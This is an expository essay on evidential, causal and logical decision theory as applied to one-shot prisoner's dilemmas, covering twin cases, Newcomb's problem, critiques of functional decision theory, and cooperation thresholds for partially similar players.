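# Logical and Causal Decision Theory in One-Shot and Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

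## The prisoner's dilemma and the rival theories of choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) follows the usual account of the game's origin, which credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In early 1950, while working on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. Staying silent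 counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting.

Philosophers and game theorists have argued about the game ever since. Much of the argument concerns what you should suppose about the other player while weighing your options.

### The payoffs

In the table your payoff comes first in each cell and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
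| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator, here 3), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 2), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone, 0). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S give the same dilemma. Defecting gets you 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, which means that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so if both follow it they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

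With these payoffs, defecting always adds 1 to your own payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds 2. So each player is in effect choosing between taking 1 and giving the other 2. When the game repeats, it also matters that two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 1.5 a round, less than the 2 they would get from steady cooperation.

The payoffs already include any concern the players have for their partners and any fear of revenge after prison, which are common first objections to the dilemma. If you would feel bad about betraying your partner, the 3 should be a smaller number, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. For readers distracted by the robbers, an overview of logical decision theory on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of that theory was developed, offers a simpler story about two charities. Each charity firmly believes that its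 own cause matters more, knows something damaging about the other, and has a private meeting with the same philanthropist.

### Three ways of supposing that you choose

A dominance argument works only if the columns of the decision table do not depend on which row you pick. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describe a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws up a table with "pass" and "fail" as its columns and concludes that not studying dominates, because she may as well have fun whether she is going to pass or fail. She mistakenly treats the result as settled, when it depends on whether she studies.

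In the prisoner's dilemma, the columns of the payoff table represent the other player's possible moves. Everyone agrees that your choice in a sealed room does not cause the other player's move. The theories of choice disagree about whether that move might still depend on your choice in some other way that matters.

The theories share most of their method. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability supposing you take that option, and add up the results. You then take the option with the highest total. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* states the disputed point as a question: "How exactly do we condition on a possible decision?" There are three main answers. In the formulas below, a is an option, s is a move by the other player, and u(a, s) is your payoff when the two meet. Each sum is over both of the other player's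 moves. The notation is adapted from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(act = a)) · u(a, s)
- Logical decision theory (LDT): V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(procedure outputs a)) · u(a, s)

The first formula contains an ordinary conditional probability, which is what you would believe about the other player if you learned that you had done a. Under EDT, you therefore choose the act that would be the best news, taking into account any correlation between your act and the rest of the world.

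The second formula uses the "do" operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. You set the act to a, cut its links to its usual causes, and recompute only what the act causally affects. Under CDT, you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

A numerical example from Arbital shows why someone would prefer the causal formula to the evidential one. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats (there was once evidence for this, though it may not have held up). A vet has certified that the cat you are about to stroke is clean. You have a 10 percent chance of already carrying the parasite, and someone who saw you stroke the cat would raise that estimate to 20 percent. Being free of the parasite is worth 100 to you, carrying it is worth 0, and stroking the cat adds 1. Under the evidential formula, stroking the cat scores 81 and abstaining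 scores something above 90, because abstaining is mildly good news about your health. Under the causal formula, stroking scores 91 and abstaining scores 90, because stroking the cat doesn't affect whether you are infected. Most decision theorists would stroke the cat. The philosopher David Lewis called the alternative "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of EDT can reply, with an argument Ellery Eells worked out in the 1980s, that someone with enough self-knowledge already has the evidence the act would supply, and so in most such cases would choose as CDT recommends.

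Supporters of LDT accept the lesson of the cat but think that CDT throws out too much. The case they start from is arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither one affects the other, but if the first displays 7336 you can be confident that the second does too, because both are working out the same sum. Now suppose that a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Had the Paris owner bought a green one, the Tokyo one would still be pink. The matching colours are a mere correlation, and the matching answers reflect what can be called logical dependence: both are outputs of the same computation. (Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence", which they define broadly enough to take in ordinary causation as a special case.)

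The third formula applies this to choice. Your decision procedure is also a computation, and it may be running in more than one place, or somebody may have predicted its output. So you suppose that the procedure has a different output, and that everything that depends on that output changes too. Levinstein and Soares summarize the idea in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The parasite doesn't run or predict your decision procedure, so LDT agrees with CDT about the cat. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict on a similar, older puzzle, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

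The three theories often recommend the same choice. Suppose you play one round against a stranger whose thinking is unrelated to yours, and you think the stranger will cooperate with probability p. This probability is the same whether you suppose that you cooperate or that you defect. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so all three theories recommend defection. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theories agree whenever the only things that correlate with your act are things it causes. They disagree when the other player is a copy of you, because p then depends on your choice under EDT and LDT but not under CDT.

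The third formula has weaker foundations than the other two, as its proponents admit. If your procedure outputs "defect" on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. Asking what would have happened had it output "cooperate" is a bit like asking what would follow if the sum were different, and there is no general theory for answering such questions. Pearl showed how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but there is no equivalent method for logical dependence, so someone applying LDT has to start with a graph that already shows which events depend on which computations. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method perhaps the largest open problem in the subject. The graph is easy to draw for an exact copy of you, since both moves depend on a single node, but it is much less clear what to draw for a player who only resembles you.

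LDT is a family of theories. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an early member, has you take account of what you have observed and then choose the best output. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has you choose the best policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation, without first ruling out the possibilities that conflict with what you have seen. Functional decision theory (FDT), according to the Alignment Forum's wiki, was an attempt to state the shared idea in general terms without settling whether to update on observations first, though Dai declined to co-author the paper because he saw his own theory as closer to EDT than to CDT. Whether to update makes no difference in a single round played in sealed rooms, because there is nothing to observe beforehand.

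CDT is better established than LDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call CDT the modern academic standard even as they argue against it, while the LessWrong overview describes LDT as a challenger that most people have never heard of. A small group, mostly of computer scientists, developed LDT, and Soares co-authored all three papers named here. The fullest statements of LDT therefore come from people who already favour it, though this is no objection to their arguments.

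### What game theory adds

Game theorists usually analyze the dilemma using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. With the payoffs in the table, either player gains 1 by switching to defection when both cooperate. When only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. When both defect, a player who switches loses 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they took it as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games.

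Both the equilibrium test and the causal formula vary one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Arbital makes the stronger claim that the standard results of game theory derive from CDT, which is fair enough for the single round.

CDT and game theory are still different things. CDT is a theory of how one agent should choose. To apply it, you need a probability for each move the other player might make, but that probability can come from any source. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), holds that there is "no special concept of rationality" for decisions that involve several agents. Game theory adds assumptions about the players' beliefs. A branch of the field, epistemic game theory, studies how those assumptions affect what the players choose, and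 the current edition of the entry defines the branch that way.

The strongest of the usual assumptions in standard game theory is that the players' rationality and payoffs are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the notion in his 1969 book *Convention*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

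A single prisoner's dilemma does not require this assumption, because you only need to know your own payoffs to see that defection dominates. The assumption becomes necessary if we lower the other player's payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1 and change nothing else. The other player now does best by matching your move. Defection still dominates for you, so you defect. The other player also defects, but only because they know your payoffs and know that you are rational. This takes one step of reasoning about another person's reasoning. Over a hundred rounds with a known end, the standard argument (backward induction, which works from the last round to the first) needs a long chain of such steps, and each step relies on what the players know about each other.

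A claim like "rational players will defect in all hundred rounds" depends on both a theory of choice and an assumption about what the players know. Changing that assumption might change the answer, even under CDT. The LessWrong overview, though critical of CDT, carefully limits its version of the claim to players who have definite common knowledge that both are rational. This rules out the possibility that one of them is playing tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

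Two questions follow, one mainly about the theory of choice and the other mainly about knowledge. The first is whether LDT leads to cooperation in a mirrored dilemma, where the other player is a copy of you, or reasons as you do, and both of you know it. This shared knowledge matters because, as Arbital concedes, two LDT agents may well defect against each other if they do not know what they are facing or do not trust their predictions enough.

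The second question is whether cooperation between causal reasoners depends too much on what they know about the last round. This question is nearly as old as the game, since John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, distinguished a fixed number of rounds from indefinite play with some chance of stopping. He noted that the second case has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until the other defects. Critics see cooperation as fragile if it vanishes once the players know the number of rounds. It is a separate question whether this fragility, if it is a fault, comes from causal reasoning or from the assumption of common knowledge.

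## One round against an exact copy

The example with which Yudkowsky and Soares introduce functional decision theory is a mirrored dilemma in a very pure form. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If you are the agent, these are your payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
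|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As with the standard payoffs, the dollar amounts reflect everything you care about. The amounts are lopsided but ranked in the usual order. In effect, you choose between keeping a thousand dollars and sending your twin a million, and your twin makes the same choice about you.

### Three calculations

CDT requires a graph of what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares draw their graphs for Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle described below, but the graphs also fit the twins once you relabel the nodes. You and your twin share a predisposition, which is at the top of the graph. One arrow runs from it to your act and another to your twin's act, and both acts lead to the outcome. To evaluate cooperation, you set your act to "cooperate", delete the arrow from the predisposition to your act, and recompute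 everything downstream. Your twin's act is not downstream of yours, so the probability that your twin cooperates, p, does not change.

- Cooperate: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- Defect: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Defecting earns you $1,000 more than cooperating for every value of p. If you know that your twin is doing the same calculation, you will soon expect your twin to defect, and p will fall towards 0. Defecting still earns you more, so you both defect and get $1,000 each.

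EDT requires only a probability for each combination of moves, not a causal graph. If you learned that you had cooperated, you would be certain that your twin had too, and likewise for defection.

- Cooperate: 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000
- Defect: 0 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

For FDT you redraw the causal graph. In place of the predisposition you put a node for the output of your decision procedure, with an arrow to your act and another to your twin's act. You then intervene on that node and leave its arrows alone. When you set it to "cooperate", both acts change, and the same happens when you set it to "defect". The sums are therefore the same as under EDT, $1,000,000 against $1,000, and you cooperate. (With the standard payoffs, EDT and FDT compare 2 with 1.)

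Your model of the world now contains a variable for the output of the procedure that consults the model. The procedure needs this variable to try out both possible outputs, but it doesn't need to know the value in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that this is circular by citing the logician Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem, which shows how to construct programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

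EDT already gets you the million, but FDT's proponents argue that it does so for a bad reason, and that the same reason will cost you money in other problems. Their main example is a blackmail letter. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. Once you have the letter, paying would be strong evidence that you have no termites, so under EDT you pay, even though paying has no effect on the termites. If t is the probability that you have them, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the expected loss under FDT as 1,000,000t + 1,000 if you pay and 1,000,000t if you refuse. You therefore refuse under FDT, as you do under CDT.

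Eells's argument about self-knowledge allows a follower of EDT to stroke the cat, but it doesn't help with the letter. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of EDT would pay even after learning exactly what they were going to do. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the versions of EDT that incorporate Eells's argument take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and by the same reasoning those versions would defect against a twin. So only the plain version of EDT reliably cooperates here.

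### The case for defecting

Suppose a friend can see into your twin's room and wants you to leave with as much money as possible. Whether the friend sees your twin cooperating or defecting, they will advise you to defect. You already know what this better-informed adviser would tell you, so it seems perverse to do anything else. The rooms could be so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. Your twin's similarity to you is good evidence about what your twin will do, but it gives you no influence over that choice, just as refusing to stroke the cat gives you no influence over the parasite.

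In 1979 David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had published ten years earlier. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

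Newcomb's problem becomes the twin dilemma if you replace the predictor with your twin. Leaving the thousand is cooperating, taking it is defecting, and you get the million if your twin leaves their own thousand. The four payoffs are the same in both problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Lewis that the problems are equivalent. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, leaving the thousand is worth $990,000 and taking it is worth $11,000 under both EDT and FDT. Under CDT, taking it is always worth $1,000 more than leaving it.

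The equivalence makes defection harder to dismiss, because many philosophers would take both boxes. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31 percent of respondents favoured taking both and 21 percent favoured taking one. Most of the rest were undecided or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The equivalence can also lead people to favour taking one box, if they are more confident about cooperating with a twin than about taking both boxes.

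The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the usual argument for cooperating "the fallacy of the twins". He accepts that two rational players of a symmetric game will make the same choice, but he objects to the next step, which compares only the outcomes where both players act alike. To find out which choice is rational, you have to ask what a player would gain by departing from it, and a player who departs from mutual cooperation gains $1,000. If the set-up makes departure impossible, Binmore thinks there are no longer two players who each have a free choice, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. A supporter of LDT could concede that the game needs another name and reply that you still have to decide which button to press.

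Copies who cooperate do better than copies who defect. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts this but denies that it makes cooperation rational. Schwarz imagines a prisoner called Twinky and her clone. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing dominates, so on Schwarz's view two rational clones both confess and serve four years more than two irrational clones who stay silent. Schwarz treats this as one of several familiar situations in which people would be better off being irrational.

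MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point by evaluating acts and characters separately. You can apply CDT to either. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. On this account, copies who cooperate benefit from having a good disposition, but their act is still a mistake.

MacAskill thinks a cooperative character benefits you for causal reasons, for instance because you will face the dilemma repeatedly or because other people can tell what sort of person you are. Neither applies to a single round in sealed rooms. But suppose your twin is a copy made of you this morning. If you resolved last night to cooperate, your copy has the same resolution, and forming it caused both of you to cooperate. So CDT favours making the resolution last night and, if it doesn't bind you, breaking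 it today. Yudkowsky and Soares think no theory with this feature can be the right account of rational choice, and they report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and call it rational.

A proposal published online in July 2026 would treat the LessWrong theories as accounts of what to commit to, on the grounds that they and the academic theories have different purposes. That would be consistent with MacAskill's distinction, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks cooperating is also right once it is too late to commit.

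Schwarz also suggests that anyone who wants to build cooperative agents could change what those agents care about. If Twinky minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence becomes her best option under CDT too, although on Schwarz's figures it only ties with confessing if the clone confesses, because the two then serve ten years in total either way. This may well be how evolution produced cooperative people, and it is sensible advice for an engineer. But it doesn't answer the original question, because a Twinky who cares that much about her clone is no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

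### Twins that cannot differ

The argument for cooperating is most persuasive when the players can't differ by accident, as psychological twins still might. Suppose you are a deterministic computer program. Somebody copies you exactly, runs the copy a long way away, and gives both of you identical inputs. If you raise your left hand, so does your copy. If you try to be unpredictable by making up a sentence and counting its letters, your copy makes up the same sentence and gets the same count. You can therefore rule out the two cells of the table in which you and your copy choose differently. You will get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and it is hard to see why you would press the button that goes with $1,000.

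Playing against an exact copy challenges the dominance argument, which compares the two cells in each column, because one of those cells is always impossible. CDT also has you choose by expected payoffs that differ from what you believe you would get. If you start out 99 percent sure that your copy will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But if you were offered a bet on how much money you would have after cooperating, you would bet everything on $1,000,000.

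A causal theorist can reply that this rules out too much. You are deterministic too, so only one of the four cells is consistent with your code. If you are going to defect, mutual cooperation is as impossible as cooperating alone. Deliberating means considering things you will not do, and the dispute is over what to hold fixed while you consider them. Yudkowsky and Soares agree on this point and argue that any principled objection to "controlling" the output of a fixed function applies equally to a deterministic follower of CDT who thinks of herself as controlling her physical act.

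They then compare CDT's method to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. Schwarz rejects the comparison because, when you imagine taking one box, you imagine your decision procedure outputting "one box", which is not impossible. This seems a fair answer for a single agent. It is less convincing with an exact copy, because you then have to imagine your procedure outputting "cooperate" while your copy, on the same inputs, still defects. That could happen only if you ran different procedures or one of you malfunctioned, and you know that neither is true. A causal theorist has to say that you should still hold your copy's move fixed, because you can't affect it, even if the situation you imagine could never arise.

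If you are selfish, CDT still recommends defecting even when you can't tell which of the two copies you are. Some people have tried to use this uncertainty to get the million without giving up CDT. But whichever copy you are, defecting causes you to have $1,000 more, and the million you could cause the other copy to have is worth nothing to you.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

Two LDT agents get a million dollars each, while two CDT agents get only a thousand each. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference should matter a great deal. They ask whether you would hide decision theory textbooks from people you love so they wouldn't learn the "correct" theory and do worse as a result.

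The causal theorist answers that the cooperators are rich because they had cooperative twins. Each cooperator took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while each defector took $1,000 rather than nothing. You could make any silly rule profitable by rewarding its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", under which you pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

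Defenders of logical decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you choose, not to how you choose it. Anyone who predictably leaves the thousand can have the million, whatever theory they follow. The complaint about rewarding irrationality is even weaker in the twin dilemma, where nobody is handing out prizes and the other player is pursuing her own interests.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the claim only to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they cannot define the class precisely. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent is always punished and other agents can escape, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. Schwarz objects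 that a causal theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair either, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. The same objection applies to the twin's move. So the definition of fairness assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* borrows a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the losses from causal reasoning are harder to explain away. Death, a perfect predictor, has already chosen to wait in whichever city he expects you to be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a coin whose outcome even Death cannot predict, and let it choose the city for you. The coin gives you an even chance of living, and without it you will certainly die. Under CDT, however, you treat Death's location as independent of your choice, so at least one of the cities appears to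 offer an even chance or better for free. That is worth at least $500, while the coin is worth $499 after subtracting its price, so you turn it down. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes this as proof that CDT overlooks a real dependence. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong in cases like this.

In MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. Nobody else is alive to learn from what you do. On MacAskill's reading of FDT, you should take Left even though you can see the bomb in it, because if your procedure output "Left",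 the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill concludes that FDT violates the very basic principle that you should take the better option when you know for certain what each will get you.

Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that you should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the predictor acted. People whose policy is to take Left whatever they see will almost never see a bomb and will almost always save $100. Another commenter noted that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated version of you saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, then your seeing one means this is the predictor's one mistake, and even updateless decision theory recommends Right. The bomb case seems to me a serious problem for some versions of LDT, but not for cooperation with a twin, because in a sealed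 room you have not seen your twin's move, so MacAskill's principle does not apply.

Schwarz's counterexample is closer to the twin case, because your father is in effect an earlier copy of you. You are deciding whether to have children and are sure that they would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT has you choose as if you were also choosing for him, so you have children and are miserable, while a follower of CDT in your position stays childless and happy.

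A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case is contradictory if your father was bound to decide as you do. Schwarz answered that he never meant the match to be perfect, and that without a perfect match he could see no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better. He granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to compare the theories problem by problem, ignoring how anyone came to face each one, and by that test CDT generally wins. He admitted that he could not prove this is the right test, and the argument about money remains unsettled on that point.

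### Supposing a different output

LDT's answer to the twin dilemma depends on supposing first that your procedure outputs "cooperate" and then that it outputs "defect". One of these suppositions must be mathematically false, like a wrong answer to a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They do not know how to define one, so they use the ready-made graph instead.

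Schwarz gives several reasons to think that the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false, they usually do so to refute it. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. Anything follows from a contradiction. If your procedure in fact outputs "defect" and you suppose that it outputs "cooperate", you can derive that your twin cooperates, but you can equally well derive that your twin defects or that the room contains a round square.

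You might try to avoid this by not drawing all the consequences. But then you remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while accepting something that contradicts them, so your degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. That undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem covers FDT. Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximize expected utility, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

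FDT is a single function that handles every decision problem, so he also asks whether supposing that it outputs cooperation here changes its outputs in other problems. If it does, you might cooperate with your twin because of the benefits of some different act in an unrelated game.

MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone provides the missing account. He tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and finds that either every statement is true there or mathematics is so different that there are no atoms, and therefore nobody to receive a million dollars.

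Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents also need to answer only questions about how other people's predictions or choices would differ, and human beings answer those fairly well. The analogy with mathematicians works best while an agent is still undecided, since she doesn't yet know which of her two suppositions is false. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the theory to cover agents who can foresee their own choices, and the analogy works less well for those agents.

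Schwarz wonders why anyone needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood here. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which is an ordinary claim that might have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related idea, imagining that you use a different decision function. They reject it because you would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts your actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the original difficulty. With twins, you would have to imagine that your twin switches functions too, and you would need a reason to imagine that.

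*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that FDT still lacks a full theory of such suppositions and an account of when two procedures count as similar, and that it needs both to succeed unless someone finds another way to specify it. Demski replied to MacAskill that much of what LDT is for does not depend on the missing theory. In a game with one player, you can define the best policy using only ordinary probabilities. But he acknowledged that this leaves out games with several players, including the one between the twins. He added that EDT has its own problems when agents are programs that can prove too much about their own actions.

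Even with a theory of these suppositions, you would need to know which objects in the world are running your procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If people there read the sign as "negative", the two calculators compute different functions. If they read it as "positive", the calculators compute the same function and write the answers differently. The machines' physical workings don't determine which description is right. On some accounts of computation, almost any sufficiently complicated system also runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might then be running yours, and you would have to imagine it changing when you changed your mind.

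An exact copy is the easiest case for LDT. You and your copy pass through the same physical states, so any interpretation of your states applies equally well to your copy's. If both are interpreted the same way, your copy is running whatever procedure you are running. To get cooperation between copies, *Cheating Death in Damascus* requires only that a future theory treat all instances of the same function as changing together. MacAskill's worry has much more force when the other player merely resembles you, or when a predictor guesses your choice from your nationality without modelling your reasoning.

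## One round against a player who reasons alike but is not identical

You will rarely play against an exact copy of yourself. A more realistic opponent has read the same arguments as you and probably reasons about the game in much the same way, but could still choose differently. Under CDT, how similar you are makes no difference, and defecting still yields 1 more. Under EDT and LDT, your choice depends on both that similarity and the payoffs. Nobody has worked out how to measure partial similarity for LDT, so the calculations below take it as given.

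### Two ways of measuring similarity

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make.

- Cooperate: pR + (1 − p)S
- Defect: pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating is better when p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), which rearranges to:

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the standard payoffs, T − S is 3 and R − P is 1, so cooperating is better only if p is above 75 percent. At 80 percent, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. With the dollar amounts from the twin dilemma, T − S is 1,001,000 and R − P is 999,000, so the threshold falls to 50.05 percent. Cooperating costs you only $1,000 and the other player's cooperation brings you $1,000,000, so even a slight tendency for them to match your choice makes cooperating worthwhile.

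A high rate of agreement is no reason to cooperate unless the other player would be likely to match you whichever choice you made. Suppose you and a stranger each cooperate 90 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. You will make the same choice 82 percent of the time, which is above the threshold. But if you defect, the stranger is still 90 percent likely to cooperate, so you get 2.8 on average instead of the 1.8 you would get by cooperating.

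You might find it easier to estimate how likely it is that the other player thinks as you do at all. Suppose that with probability q they run your decision procedure, and so choose whatever you choose. Otherwise they choose independently, and cooperate with probability r. With the standard payoffs:

- Cooperate: 2q + (1 − q) × 2r
- Defect: q + (1 − q) × (2r + 1)

The first line minus the second is 2q − 1, so cooperating is better when q is above 1/2. The probability r cancels out because defecting against someone who chooses independently gains you 1 whether they cooperate or not. It would matter in a prisoner's dilemma where T − R differs from P − S. Cooperating with someone who runs your procedure also gains you 1, so you only need to know which kind of player is more likely. With the twin dilemma's dollars, cooperating gains you $999,000 if the other player runs your procedure and costs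 you $1,000 if not, so q only has to be above 0.1 percent.

The thresholds of 75 percent for p and 1/2 for q agree if an independent player cooperates half the time. Such a player matches you half the time by chance, whatever you choose, so the total probability of a match is q + (1 − q)/2, which is 75 percent when q is 1/2. If independent players always defect, the probability of a match depends on your choice, so no single value of p can describe it. When q is 1/2, the other player matches you half the time if you cooperate and every time if you defect.

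Both calculations depend on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. This difference is 2p − 1 in the first calculation and q in the second. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the difference is more than 1/2.

Under CDT the difference is always zero. Under EDT it includes every correlation between your choices, while under LDT it includes only those that come from related reasoning. If you and a stranger had the same strict grandmother, who left you both inclined to cooperate out of habit, your cooperating is evidence that the stranger will cooperate, just as not stroking the cat is evidence that you don't have the parasite. EDT might then recommend cooperating where LDT recommends defecting.

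EDT may recommend defecting even against an exact copy of yourself if you both choose partly at random. An August 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, works through the possibilities with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are the standard payoffs with 1 subtracted from each. You and your copy have the same probability of cooperating but make separate random draws. If you know the probability exactly, your own move gives you no evidence about your copy's, and EDT recommends defecting. If you know only that the probability is either 0 or 100 percent, you can infer your copy's move from your own, and EDT recommends cooperating.

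Between these extremes, suppose you think every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Cooperating raises your estimate that your copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. The difference is only 1/3, so you defect. If you give more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100 percent, using a standard U-shaped distribution called the Jeffreys prior, the estimates are 3/4 and 1/4, and EDT is indifferent. So an EDT follower who learns more about their own habits might stop cooperating with a copy, even though the copy is as similar as before.

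### Are all rational players twins?

Isaac King argues in *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that common knowledge of rationality makes every pair of players alike in the relevant way, in which case you would not need to estimate p or q. King reasons that the game is the same for both players, so if rationality requires a particular choice of one, it requires the same choice of the other. Both players know this, so they know that the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Since both prefer mutual cooperation, they cooperate.

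King compares this with playing against a replica of yourself. If the replica had different hair or liked different food, you would have no new reason to defect, because the two of you would still decide in the same way. King thinks any two players will do so if both are rational. You also don't need to be certain that the other player will choose as you do, since with prison terms of 0 to 3 years King arrives at the same 75 percent threshold.

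One commenter agreed that it would be insane to defect against a perfect twin, but denied that all rational players are twins. Rationality places some conditions on what an agent chooses, but two rational agents can still reach their choices by quite different procedures and have different beliefs about each other. The commenter added that symmetry can't rule out mutual defection, which is just as symmetric as mutual cooperation.

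King could answer that different procedures often compute the same thing. A calculator and an abacus work differently, but both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who proposed a similar argument in 1983 and called it "superrationality", also compared reasoning to arithmetic. On this view, if there is a correct choice, all ideal reasoners will find it.

But this doesn't tell you what to suppose when you consider each option. If rationality in fact requires defection and you ask what would happen if you cooperated, you could be supposing that rationality requires cooperation after all, in which case the other player cooperates too. Or you could be supposing that you make a mistake, in which case the other player still defects. The fact that you are both rational concerns what you will actually do, and is consistent with either supposition. So Binmore's question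 about what a player would gain by departing from the rational choice applies here too.

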